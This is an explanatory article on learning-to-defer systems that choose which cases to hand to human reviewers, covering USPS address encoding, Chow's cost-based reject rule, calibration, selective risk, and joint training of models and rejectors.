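# Learning to Defer: How AI Systems Decide Which Cases to Hand to Humans

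## What handing a case to a person involves

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that studies systems which decide some cases themselves and pass the rest to a person. A case is any item that needs a decision, such as a medical scan, an insurance claim, a customer's request, or one step in a software agent's work. Passing a case on is called deferral, and the person's decision then stands. Most of the research is about how the system should choose which cases to defer.

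The United States Postal Service (USPS) has run a system of this kind since the 1990s. When a letter arrives without a barcode, a computer reader scans the address and looks for a match in a database. If it finds one, a machine prints a barcode on the envelope, which sorting machines use at later stops. *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, by Srihari and Setlur, explains that if the reader finds no match, it sends an image of the address to a remote encoding center, where a human keyer types in the address information. The usual causes are an illegible or missing line, a confusing "SW" in a street grid, or a sheet of paper that has slipped behind the envelope's window. The letter stays at the sorting facility, and the result comes back in time for a barcode sorter to mark the envelope and keep it in the automated stream.

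A keyer spends around 3.5 seconds on each image and handles 900 images an hour, according to Holli Apodaca, a supervisor at the center in Salt Lake City. The work also draws on knowledge that no address database holds. NALC's *The Remote Encoding Center* (2022), an article from the letter carriers' union, describes an envelope addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. The keyer could not turn that into a street address either, but the envelope had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office in the hope that someone there would know the house. Keyers also fail to resolve some addresses. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Bad Handwriting?*, the center checks what they type against the USPS database, and mail that still has no match goes to the Mail Recovery Center, the postal service's dead letter office. The research literature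 calls the person who receives deferred cases the expert, but the word does not imply that the person is always right.

### Three ways to combine a human and a model

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways people and AI can work together into three basic workflows: assistance, combination and delegation.

In assistance, the model gives advice and the human decides. For example, a radiologist might look at a computer's reading of a scan before writing the report.

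In combination, the human and the model both answer, and a rule merges their answers. Astronomers have found supernovae by merging volunteers' votes with the output of an image classifier. One merging method weights the human's answer by that person's past record. Suppose a model gives a skin lesion a 60% chance of being melanoma and a 40% chance of being harmless, and the doctor calls it harmless. This doctor recognises 80% of harmless lesions and mistakes 20% of melanomas for harmless ones. Multiplying each of the model's probabilities by the matching figure from the doctor's record gives 0.12 for melanoma and 0.32 for harmless, so the merged answer is "harmless" with a probability of about 73%. This calculation works only if the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's once the true condition is fixed, which is not the case if both tend to misjudge the same blurry images.

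Learning to defer is a form of delegation, which means that either the model or the human decides each case alone. In content moderation on online platforms, for example, a model removes the obviously prohibited posts, and ambiguous ones go to people who can judge the cultural context.

Assistance and combination, in their basic forms, need a person on every case, whereas delegation lets a person handle only some of them. However, the system has to assign each case before the person has looked at it. A doctor may know something about a patient that is not in the file, but cannot use it if the model keeps the case.

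*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) also has three families but divides them differently. Its "learning to abstain" is roughly delegation. The other two are human oversight, in which a dermatologist, for example, accepts or rejects the machine's decision on each image, and "learning together", in which the machine explains its reasoning and the human can correct it over several rounds. Working systems also combine the forms. USPS's *Chapter 2*, an official account of postal operations in the early 2000s, describes delegation followed by assistance, in which keyers often get the reader's partial result along with the image and need only a few keystrokes to finish the job.

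### The parts of a deferral system

A case passes first to the **model**, which produces an answer: an address, a diagnosis, a reply to a customer.

The system's answer comes with a **confidence** score, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, usually gives each one a probability. The common practice is to take the highest of these as the confidence, as Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) explain in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*. A large language model writes free text, so there is no short list of answers to compare. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use a standard workaround, which is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how many of the answers agree. Broad agreement suggests that the answer is right but doesn't guarantee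 it, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

The **rejector** decides, for each case, whether the model or the human answers. The simplest kind compares the model's confidence with a fixed number, but a rejector can also be a trained model. Garris and Wilson, in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, compared the two designs on hand-printed text at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One applied a cut-off to the classifier's strongest output. The other was a second neural network that used all of the classifier's outputs to accept or reject the result. In learning to defer, the rejector also weighs the model's chance of error on the case against the human's.

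The fixed number is the **threshold**, the confidence below which a case goes to a person. The choice of threshold largely determines how much work people get. To have the model keep 80% of cases, a developer can rank cases not used in training by confidence and set the threshold just above the lowest fifth. Yes-or-no decisions may have two cut-offs. In one design from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the model gives each case a score between 0 and 1. Low scores count as "no", high scores count as "yes", and everything in between goes to the human.

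Deferred cases join a **human queue**. People work at a limited speed, so each case sent to them delays the ones behind it. Much of the theory leaves out this queue and treats the expert as answering at once. Saketos and colleagues include it by penalizing their system for each wrong answer it lets through, each review, and each query left waiting. The best threshold for deferring therefore changes with the backlog, and once the queue is full, the system returns the model's answer regardless of its confidence.

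The last part is **feedback**. When a person finishes a case, the system can compare the person's answer with the model's and learn how far to trust a given level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues stress that the system gets no information about whether an answer it accepted was right, and gets it for a deferred answer only after the case has waited in the queue.

The post office has also found it easier to measure how much mail its address readers leave to people than how many mistakes they make on the rest. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* describes two measures for an address reader: the encode rate, which is the share of mail the reader turns into a barcode, and the error rate. The machines can measure the encode rate as they run. Measuring the error rate requires a set of images whose correct answers people have already established, which is so expensive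 that the evaluators planned to check only a sample of their test images.

### Calibration, coverage and escalation rate

A confidence score is useful to a rejector only if it means what it appears to mean. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the actual frequency, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose an address reader handles 1,000 letters and its confidence takes just four values:

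| Stated confidence | Letters | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 6 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

This reader is calibrated because in every row the share of right answers equals the stated confidence. If it had been right on only 150 of the 200 letters in the second row, it would be overconfident there, and anyone who relied on the 90% would let through 50 errors instead of the 20 they expected.

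Calibration alone is not enough to pick out the letters that need a person. A reader that gave every one of these 1,000 letters a confidence of 89.9% would also be calibrated, since it gets 899 of them right, but all the letters would have the same score. Nalisnick and colleagues treat this as the weakest form of calibration, in which all cases form a single group. A rejector needs confidence that is right on average within much smaller groups and ranks the likely errors lowest.

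With the threshold set at 80%, the reader decides the 800 letters in the top two rows and people receive the other 200. Coverage, the share of all cases the system decides itself, is 80%. The escalation rate, the share it hands to a human, is 20%. The two always add up to 100%, so you can work out either one from the other.

### Where the idea came from

The field began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the design with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. The resulting design had one output channel for each character and another for rejection. In the 2010s, as Ruggieri and Pugnana recount, El-Yaniv, Wiener and Geifman developed the theory of selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest, but the theory did not cover who handles those. Madras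 and colleagues then added the human to the calculation in a 2018 conference paper, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, credit with introducing the learning-to-defer problem.

### What the evidence has to answer

Anyone judging such a system needs to know whether routing cases between the AI and the human works better than using either alone. They also need to know whether the escalation rate falls over time and, if so, why.

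It is hard for a person and a machine together to make fewer errors than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it depends on which cases the person gets wrong. In the example of the 1,000 letters, the reader alone makes 101 errors. Suppose a keyer who handled every letter would make 50. With the threshold at 80%, the reader makes 26 errors on the 800 letters it keeps, and the keyer's errors on the other 200 are added to those.

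If only 20 of the keyer's 50 errors are among the 200 hard letters and the rest are on easy mail, the reader and keyer together make 46 errors, fewer than either makes alone. If 40 of the 50 are among the hard letters, the total is 66, which is still far better than the reader alone but worse than leaving everything to the keyer. The reader, the threshold and the keyer's overall accuracy are the same in both cases. A test that compares the system only with the AI alone would show an improvement in both, and would miss that the second system does worse than the keyer alone.

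Sometimes the model should keep a case even when its prediction is uncertain. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even worse at it. A rejector that uses only the model's uncertainty sends those patients to the doctor, who misdiagnoses more of them than the model would.

The escalation rate can fall for largely unrelated reasons, and two of them affected the mail at once. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that machines can now read about 99% of addresses, up from fewer than half in the 1990s. It attributes the closure of all but one of the encoding centers to better character recognition and a big decline in handwritten letters. That decline is a distribution shift, a change in the incoming cases, and it would have cut the keyers' work even if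 the machines had not improved. The escalation rate alone does not show how much each cause contributed.

A manager can also lower the escalation rate quickly by lowering the confidence threshold. If the threshold for the 1,000 letters drops from 80% to 50%, the escalation rate drops from 20% to 5%. The reader itself has not changed, but it now makes 71 errors on the letters it keeps instead of 26. Overconfidence has much the same effect even at a fixed threshold, because more cases clear it when stated confidence rises and accuracy does not.

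The deferral rate can also fall for a more legitimate reason while the language model stays fixed. Saketos and colleagues propose a method that starts by assuming the model's answers are always wrong at every level of confidence, which favours deferral early on, when the system has few labels. As experts give their verdicts, the system raises its accuracy estimates towards the model's true accuracy and can keep cases that it would have handed over at the start.

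## Abstaining when confidence is low

Chow worked out where the confidence threshold should be when a mistake and a handover both have a known price.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and d for handing the case to a person. Let p be the highest probability the model gives to any possible answer. If the system answers, it should pick that answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The penalty for handing over is always d. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is no more than d, which means when p is at least 1 − d.

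Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so if an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, d is 5/50, or 0.1, and the threshold is 0.9. At 95% confidence, answering costs $2.50 on average, half the price of a review. At 80% confidence, it costs $10 on average, so a review is cheaper.

At these prices, the address reader from the previous section should answer the 600 letters at 99% confidence and hand the 200 at 70% or 40% to people. The 200 letters at 90% cost $5 each either way. The total cost is $2,300, compared with $5,050 if the reader answers everything and $5,000 if people review everything.

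Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply the same rule to quantum measurements and show that it sometimes defers no cases. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so the expected cost of answering is at most half the cost of an error. If an error costs $50, a review that costs more than $25 is never worth paying for.

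A system can learn which side of the threshold a case is on without estimating the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

### How errors trade against handovers

Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) that the error rate can be derived from the rejection rate, his term for the escalation rate. This error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of cases, including those that people handle.

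Suppose d rises slightly, so that the threshold falls and the system keeps a few more cases. Those cases were right at the threshold, so each has a chance d of being wrong. The error rate therefore rises by d times the fall in the rejection rate. Adding up these small steps gives

E(d) = −∫ s dR(s), with s running from 0 to d,

where R(s) is the rejection rate when a handover costs s. The minus sign is there because R falls as s rises.

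For the 1,000 letters, keeping the 60% with a 1% chance of error adds 0.6 percentage points to the error rate. Keeping the next 20%, with a 10% chance of error, adds 2 points. The total is 2.6%, which matches the 26 errors counted earlier, and we can calculate it without checking any addresses. This would be useful to the post office, where measuring the error rate is expensive. But the calculation assumes the model's probabilities are correct, so if they are wrong, the estimated error rate is wrong too.

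Handovers also have diminishing returns. Compared with having the reader answer everything, handing over the first 50 letters removes 30 errors, and handing over the next 150 removes another 45. Handing over the 200 after that removes only 20, and the last 600 only 6.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derive a limit on the share of cases handed to humans from the same rule. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, every case handed over has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so a calibrated model that would make 3% errors if it answered everything can hand over at most 30% of cases. If a better model would make only 1% errors, the limit drops to 10%. This is one way real improvement lowers the escalation rate, but it requires the threshold to stay fixed and the confidence to stay calibrated.

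### Selective risk and the risk–coverage curve

Many organisations cannot put a price on an error or a handover. Ruggieri and Pugnana call the choice heavily dependent on context, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The alternative is to set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system chose to answer. At 80% coverage the address reader makes 26 errors on 800 letters, a selective risk of 3.25%. (Chow's error rate is lower, at 2.6%, because it divides by all 1,000.)

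A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. For the address reader it passes through these points:

| Lowest confidence kept | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 6 of 600 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 26 of 800 | 3.25% | 0% |
| 70% | 95% | 71 of 950 | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 100% | 101 of 1,000 | 10.1% | 10.1% |

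A manager can read it in two ways. One who can accept 4% errors looks for the highest coverage with a risk below 4%, which is 80%, and needs staff for the remaining 20% of the mail. One with staff for only 5% of the mail starts from 95% coverage and finds that 7.5% of the reader's answers will be wrong.

The shape of the curve depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were pure noise, the curve would be flat at 10.1%, because handing over random letters removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The last column of the table shows the ideal case, in which all 899 right answers rank above all 101 wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the real curve and this ideal the selective-classification gap (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025).

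### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 2% errors on a test sample may do worse on new cases, because the sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method allows for this. It needs a trained model, a target risk and a set of labelled cases that the model did not train on, and it works as follows:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
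2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk, which is the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the search range each time.

Suppose the system keeps 100 held-out cases and gets them all right. If its true error rate were b, the chance of a perfect run would be (1 − b)^100, which is 5% when b is about 3%. A perfect score on 100 cases therefore shows with 95% certainty that the error rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 cases without an error. Trying more thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method divides the permitted probability of failure among them.

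Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's five best guesses. They required an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% certainty. A standard network, ResNet-50, answered for 59% of new images and was wrong on 1.9% of those. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, they used another network and required its single best guess to be right. With the same 2% limit, it could answer for only 21% of the images, so people would have had to handle the other 79%.

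A system also needs enough labelled cases to choose its threshold. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a network that sorts small images into ten categories, with a 5% limit on the error rate among the images it kept. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, the network kept 85% of test images under the best score and was wrong on 2% of them. The error rate was so far below the limit because the bounds had to hold at once for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which made them conservative. As a result, people receive some cases that the system could safely have kept. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold could be certified for two of the five scores, so a system using either one would have had to hand over every image.

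Conformal prediction also uses held-out labelled cases, but in its basic form it returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A developer can let the system answer when the set has one member and hand the other cases to a human. However, the 90% applies to all cases together. If half the sets have one member and all the misses fall among those, 20% of the system's answers are wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes conformal methods that avoid this problem by using the held-out data to reach a desired accuracy on the answered cases.

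### Where the score comes from

All these methods can use any confidence score, but with a poor one, the system must hand more cases to people to keep risk at the same level. Confidence scores commonly come from three sources.

**The model's own top probability** requires no extra computation. A neural network's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence score.

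**Ensembles** train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Cases on which the networks disagree get lower confidence scores. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, so researchers have also tried a less demanding approximation called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times with some of its units switched off at random and measures how much the output varies. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet test, at 60% coverage and with one guess per image, Monte Carlo dropout had an error rate above 20%, compared with 10% when the network's top probability was used as the confidence score.

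**A trained abstention head** is an extra output that learns when to answer. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) uses a network with three heads. One predicts the label, and another decides whether to answer. Training minimises the selective risk plus a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall from a target coverage. Without the penalty, the network could reduce its risk by answering almost nothing. The third head, used only in training, must predict every training case, which stops the network from specialising in a subset of cases before it has learned useful features.

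The idea is like letting a student who must answer only five of ten exam questions study the five easiest topics. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.32% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.42% for the top probability. That is a difference of about seven mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. At 95% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 4.16%, compared with 4.55% for the top probability.

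SelectiveNet also missed its coverage targets at first. A network trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of new images, and a top-probability threshold chosen on the training images did worse, answering only 60%. Resetting the threshold on held-out images corrects this. Those images don't need labels, because coverage doesn't depend on which answers are right.

### What limits the ranking

Later comparisons have mostly found the top probability hard to beat. Gogulapati tested whether it helps to add a measure of how far an image lies from typical examples of its predicted class, and compared how often each method ranked a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. The top probability did so 92% of the time, distance alone 82%, and a combination of distance, top probability and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes) 88%.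 The study trained only one network on one dataset, so it is weak evidence against distance measures in general.

Rabanser and Papernot looked for the causes of the gap between real curves and the ideal one, and they list five:

- Some cases are ambiguous, so that even the best possible model would get them wrong.
- The model may be too weak for the task.
- The score may rank cases in the wrong order.
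- Small samples make the threshold and the measured risk unreliable.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the incoming cases may change.

Their experiments showed that the first two causes matter a lot. Larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, while networks fell further from it on images with more disputed labels. Handing these ambiguous images to people may not produce a right answer, since people disagree about them too.

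The experiments also showed why calibration often fails to help. If a developer corrects an overconfident model by lowering all its scores without changing their order, the system keeps the same cases at any given coverage and so makes the same errors. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about the scores of language models.

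One popular correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number. This can reorder cases slightly, but when Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks of different sizes, it improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes which cases rank lowest. An ensemble is therefore a better choice than recalibration for a developer who has the extra computing power.

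### When confidence misleads

Calibration still matters to anyone who sets the threshold from costs, because Chow's rule treats the score as a probability. The overconfident address reader from the previous section made 50 errors on the 200 letters it scored at 90% confidence. Chow's rule gives no reason to prefer review at that score, but the errors cost $2,500, and reviewing all 200 letters would have cost $1,000. A threshold chosen on labelled held-out cases avoids this mistake, since it depends on the errors the model actually made. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes another fix, a separate threshold for each class. It shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and gets better results with class-specific thresholds on satellite and aerial images.

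Neither repair protects against a distribution shift. The guarantees described above assume that new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on artificially corrupted images and on cancer images from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. As the shift grew more severe, the curve moved further from the ideal and the networks made more errors with high confidence. The system does not send these errors to a person, so the escalation rate can stay steady while the system gets worse.

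A rejector can instead abstain on cases unlike the training data, which Ruggieri and Pugnana call novelty rejection. They cite a medical system that makes no predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. This method catches unfamiliar cases that the model has high confidence in, but the developer must decide what counts as unfamiliar.

Handing over more cases can make the remaining answers less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) tries to identify when abstention helps steadily and when it can do harm. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for one group.

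The study used five datasets on which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because many are still untreated. The other datasets covered hair colour in photographs, toxic online comments, birds against different backgrounds, and whether one sentence follows from another.

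The researchers trained standard models for average accuracy and divided each dataset into groups by the true label and the shortcut feature. They then raised the threshold and measured accuracy in each group separately. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy fared differently:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the worst group as the threshold rose |
|---|---|
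| Hair colour | Fell |
| Birds, X-rays, toxic comments | Rose at some thresholds and fell at others |
| Sentence pairs | Rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage |

Even on the sentence pairs the gap widened, because the second-worst group went from 77% to 95% over the same range.

Raising the confidence threshold can lower accuracy on a group that the model usually gets wrong, such as the worst group in the hair-colour data. The model's low-confidence answers for such a group are right about half the time, but its confident answers are mostly wrong because the shortcut strongly favours the wrong label. A higher threshold removes the low-confidence answers first and leaves the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved that accuracy falls steadily in this situation if the distribution of confidence is symmetric and meets a condition that bell curves satisfy.

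They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across groups at random. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. Training models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst reduced the problem. Accuracy in the worst groups then rose consistently as the models abstained more often, but this training requires group labels, which many developers lack.

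The study measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept, and no person judged the rest. A group with poor accuracy on those cases might still do well overall if most of its cases went to a person who judged them correctly.

### The human as a fixed cost

Chow's rule also ignores the person who receives the case, applying the same penalty d to every handover regardless of who that person is or what they decide. *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of a telephone system that routes a caller to a customer representative. The calculation includes the cost of the representative's time but not the chance that the representative gives a wrong answer.

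If reviewers make mistakes at a constant rate, the threshold is easy to correct. A reviewer who is wrong on 4% of cases adds an expected $2 in errors to the $5 cost of review, so each handover costs $7 on average and the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.86.

But suppose the reviewer is wrong on 30% of smudged letters and 1% of the rest. Handing over a smudged letter then costs $20 on average, so the model should keep it when more than 60% confident. Handing over any other letter costs $5.50 on average, which puts the threshold at 89%, so no single confidence threshold is right for both kinds of letter.

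## Learning when the human is the better judge

When a reviewer is good at some kinds of cases and poor at others, the rejector needs estimates of both the reviewer's and the model's accuracy on each case.

### The optimal rule

Let p again be the model's top probability, and let a be the probability that the human gets the case right. The chance of an error is 1 − p if the model answers and 1 − a if the human does, so the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever a is greater than p. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* for a model whose probabilities are the true ones, given the information the system has about the case.

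Reviews also take time. Let c be the loss from a review, as a fraction of the loss from an error. If the human is right with probability a and the system with probability p, deferring has an average loss of 1 − a + c, and the system should defer only when a − p is greater than c. Chow's rule is the special case where the human is never wrong, so a = 1 and the system defers when p is below 1 − c.

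Suppose an AI and a human could each decide the following 1,000 cases, and the AI's confidence matches its accuracy on each kind:

| Kind of case | Cases | AI right | Human right | Human's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 98% | 95% | −3 points |
| Blurred | 200 | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
| Needs context | 100 | 80% | 96% | +16 points |

The AI alone gets 906 of the 1,000 cases right, and the human alone gets 905. Suppose the human has time for 100 cases, an escalation rate of 10%. If the system sends the cases with the lowest confidence, all 100 are blurred ones, where the human is barely better, and the total rises to 908. If it instead sends the 100 cases that need context, the total rises to 922 at the same escalation rate.

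A confidence threshold can hand over the cases that need context only by also handing over all 200 blurred ones. That takes 300 handovers and gets 926 cases right, the most this pair can achieve, but the extra 200 handovers add only four right answers.

With errors at $50 and reviews at $5, as before, blurred cases are not worth deferring. Reviewing one saves an average of $1 in errors, while reviewing a case that needs context saves $8. Deferring only the cases that need context costs $4,400 in total, compared with $4,700 for the AI alone. Chow's rule, with its threshold at 90%, defers both kinds and costs $5,200, so in this example it is worse than never deferring.

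### Training the model and the rejector together

In the example, the human's accuracy on each kind of case is known. A real system has to learn it from past cases. Each training record needs the case, the human's answer and the correct answer, which makes the data expensive. For chest X-rays, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) taking the correct answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the human's answer from a radiologist outside that group.

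Madras and colleagues trained the model and the rejector at the same time. Their system has two outputs for each case, a prediction and a probability π of deferring, and the loss for the case is

(1 − π) × (model's loss) + π × (human's loss).

Training raises π, the probability of deferring, on cases where the human's loss is smaller than the model's, and lowers it where the model's loss is smaller. If the human's loss is the same on every case, the formula reduces to the older one, which has a fixed penalty for each rejection. Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so the experiments used partly simulated decision-makers, including a strongly biased one and an inconsistent one. Deferral made the combined human-model systems more accurate or less biased.

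This loss can fail badly, though. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to more than two classes and tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with a simulated human who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The system learned never to defer, because as the network fitted its training images, its own loss fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so keeping every case looked better.

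### A "defer" class

Developers train the system by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the number of errors. They don't minimise the error count directly because a tiny change to a network's weights usually changes no decisions, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. A network that chooses among ten answers gets an eleventh output, "defer", and the softmax turns all eleven into positive shares that add up to 1. The system picks the largest share, and if that is "defer", the human decides. Writing q for the shares, the loss for one training case is

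L = −log q(correct answer) − r × log q(defer),

where r is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second rewards a large share for "defer", but only on cases where the human was right.

To see why this leads to the optimal rule, take a large number of cases that look identical to the system. Let η(k) be the fraction of them in which k is the correct answer, and let a be the fraction that the human gets right. The average loss is then

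−Σ η(k) log q(k) − a log q(defer).

A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are in proportion to the weights in front of the logarithms. The weights add up to 1 + a, because the η(k) add up to 1. The best shares are therefore

q(k) = η(k)/(1 + a) and q(defer) = a/(1 + a).

Every share has the same denominator, so "defer" comes out largest exactly when a is greater than the largest η(k), which is p.

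Suppose each case in the earlier example has two possible answers. For a case that needs context, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20 for the answers and 0.96 for the human. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.96 gives shares of 41%, 10% and 49%, so the system defers because the human's share is the largest. For a routine case, the shares are 50%, 1% and 49%, and the model narrowly keeps it.

### Estimates above 100%

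Solving the same formula for the human's accuracy, a, gives the estimate a = q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)). If q(defer) is 49%, the estimate is 0.49/0.51, or about 96%.

At the exact minimum, the share for "defer" is never more than one half, because a is never more than 1. But a trained network does not reach the exact minimum, and the softmax allows larger shares. A share of 60%, for example, would mean the human has a 150% chance of being right.

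In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated chance that the human was right exceeded 100% for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. After they capped the estimates at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was still 7.6 percentage points.

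One possible reason is that the exact minimum of the training loss looks odd. If the model can only guess between two answers and the human is always right, the shares that minimize the loss are 25% for each answer and 50% for "defer". A network that gives "defer" 98% makes the same correct decision, and training may well produce such a network.

The decision to defer can be right even when the estimate is impossible. But adding a review cost after training requires knowing how much a exceeds p. A hospital also needs to know this to predict how often its doctors will be wrong on the cases they receive.

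Verma and Nalisnick's repair gives each output its own yes-or-no question. Each answer's output estimates whether that answer is correct, and the "defer" output estimates whether the human will be right. Let g be an output before any conversion to a probability, and let φ(t) = log(1 + e^−t), which is small when t is large and positive. The loss for one case is the sum of three parts:

- φ(g) for the correct answer
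- φ(−g) for each wrong answer
- φ(g) for "defer" if the human was right, or φ(−g) if the human was wrong

The system estimates the human's accuracy as 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the "defer" output, so the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. As before, the system follows the largest output, and the minimum of the loss again matches the optimal rule. In the CIFAR-10 test, the gap between estimated and actual accuracy fell to 3.0 points. Accuracy did not drop on hate speech, galaxy images or skin lesions.

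With this method, the probabilities for the different answers no longer add up to 1, so only the top one is usable as an estimate. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

### Joint training or a finished model

In a simpler approach, the developer trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then trains a second model to predict when the human is right. The system defers when the second model's estimate is higher than the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this also reaches the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function.

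The argument for joint training depends on models being limited. For example, a model might only be able to draw a straight line between sick and healthy patients, while a human diagnoses the larger of two patient groups perfectly. A line fitted to all the patients may not separate sick from healthy well in either group. Joint training can fit the line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

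Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 datasets along these lines, and joint training beat the separately trained pair by 6.4 percentage points on average. This gain required changing the loss to drop the first term on every case the human had got right, so the model was not trained to predict those answers. With the loss as written above, joint training only matched the separate pair. The altered loss also lacks the proof that its minimum matches the optimal rule.

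Joint training seems to help when data are scarce, since it trains one network instead of two. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a simulated human, joint training reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for two separately trained networks.

Another test used crowdworkers' answers for 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The simulated human, who drew answers at random from the crowdworkers', was right 95.2% of the time. The separately trained pair got 95.1%, no better than the human alone. Joint training, with predicted human errors filled in for the photographs that had no human answers, reached 96.3%. But it sent 48% of the photographs to the human, compared with 21% for the separately trained pair, so some of its advantage may come from using more human work.

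Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the classifier or the human alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated human, but 0.45 for the separately trained pair. Joint training did not significantly reduce the pair's gap.

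Joint training can also make the model worse at its own task. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, credit Narasimhan and colleagues with identifying this underfitting in 2022 and proposing a correction that a developer applies after training. The underfitting can arise with the loss that has a "defer" class, because a case the human got right contributes two terms instead of one and so has about twice the influence on the network. Those tend to be the easy cases, so the hard ones near the boundary between keeping and deferring count for relatively less.

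Retraining a large model for every deferral system is also expensive. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and trains only the rejector. The optimal rule for a fixed model is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of review.

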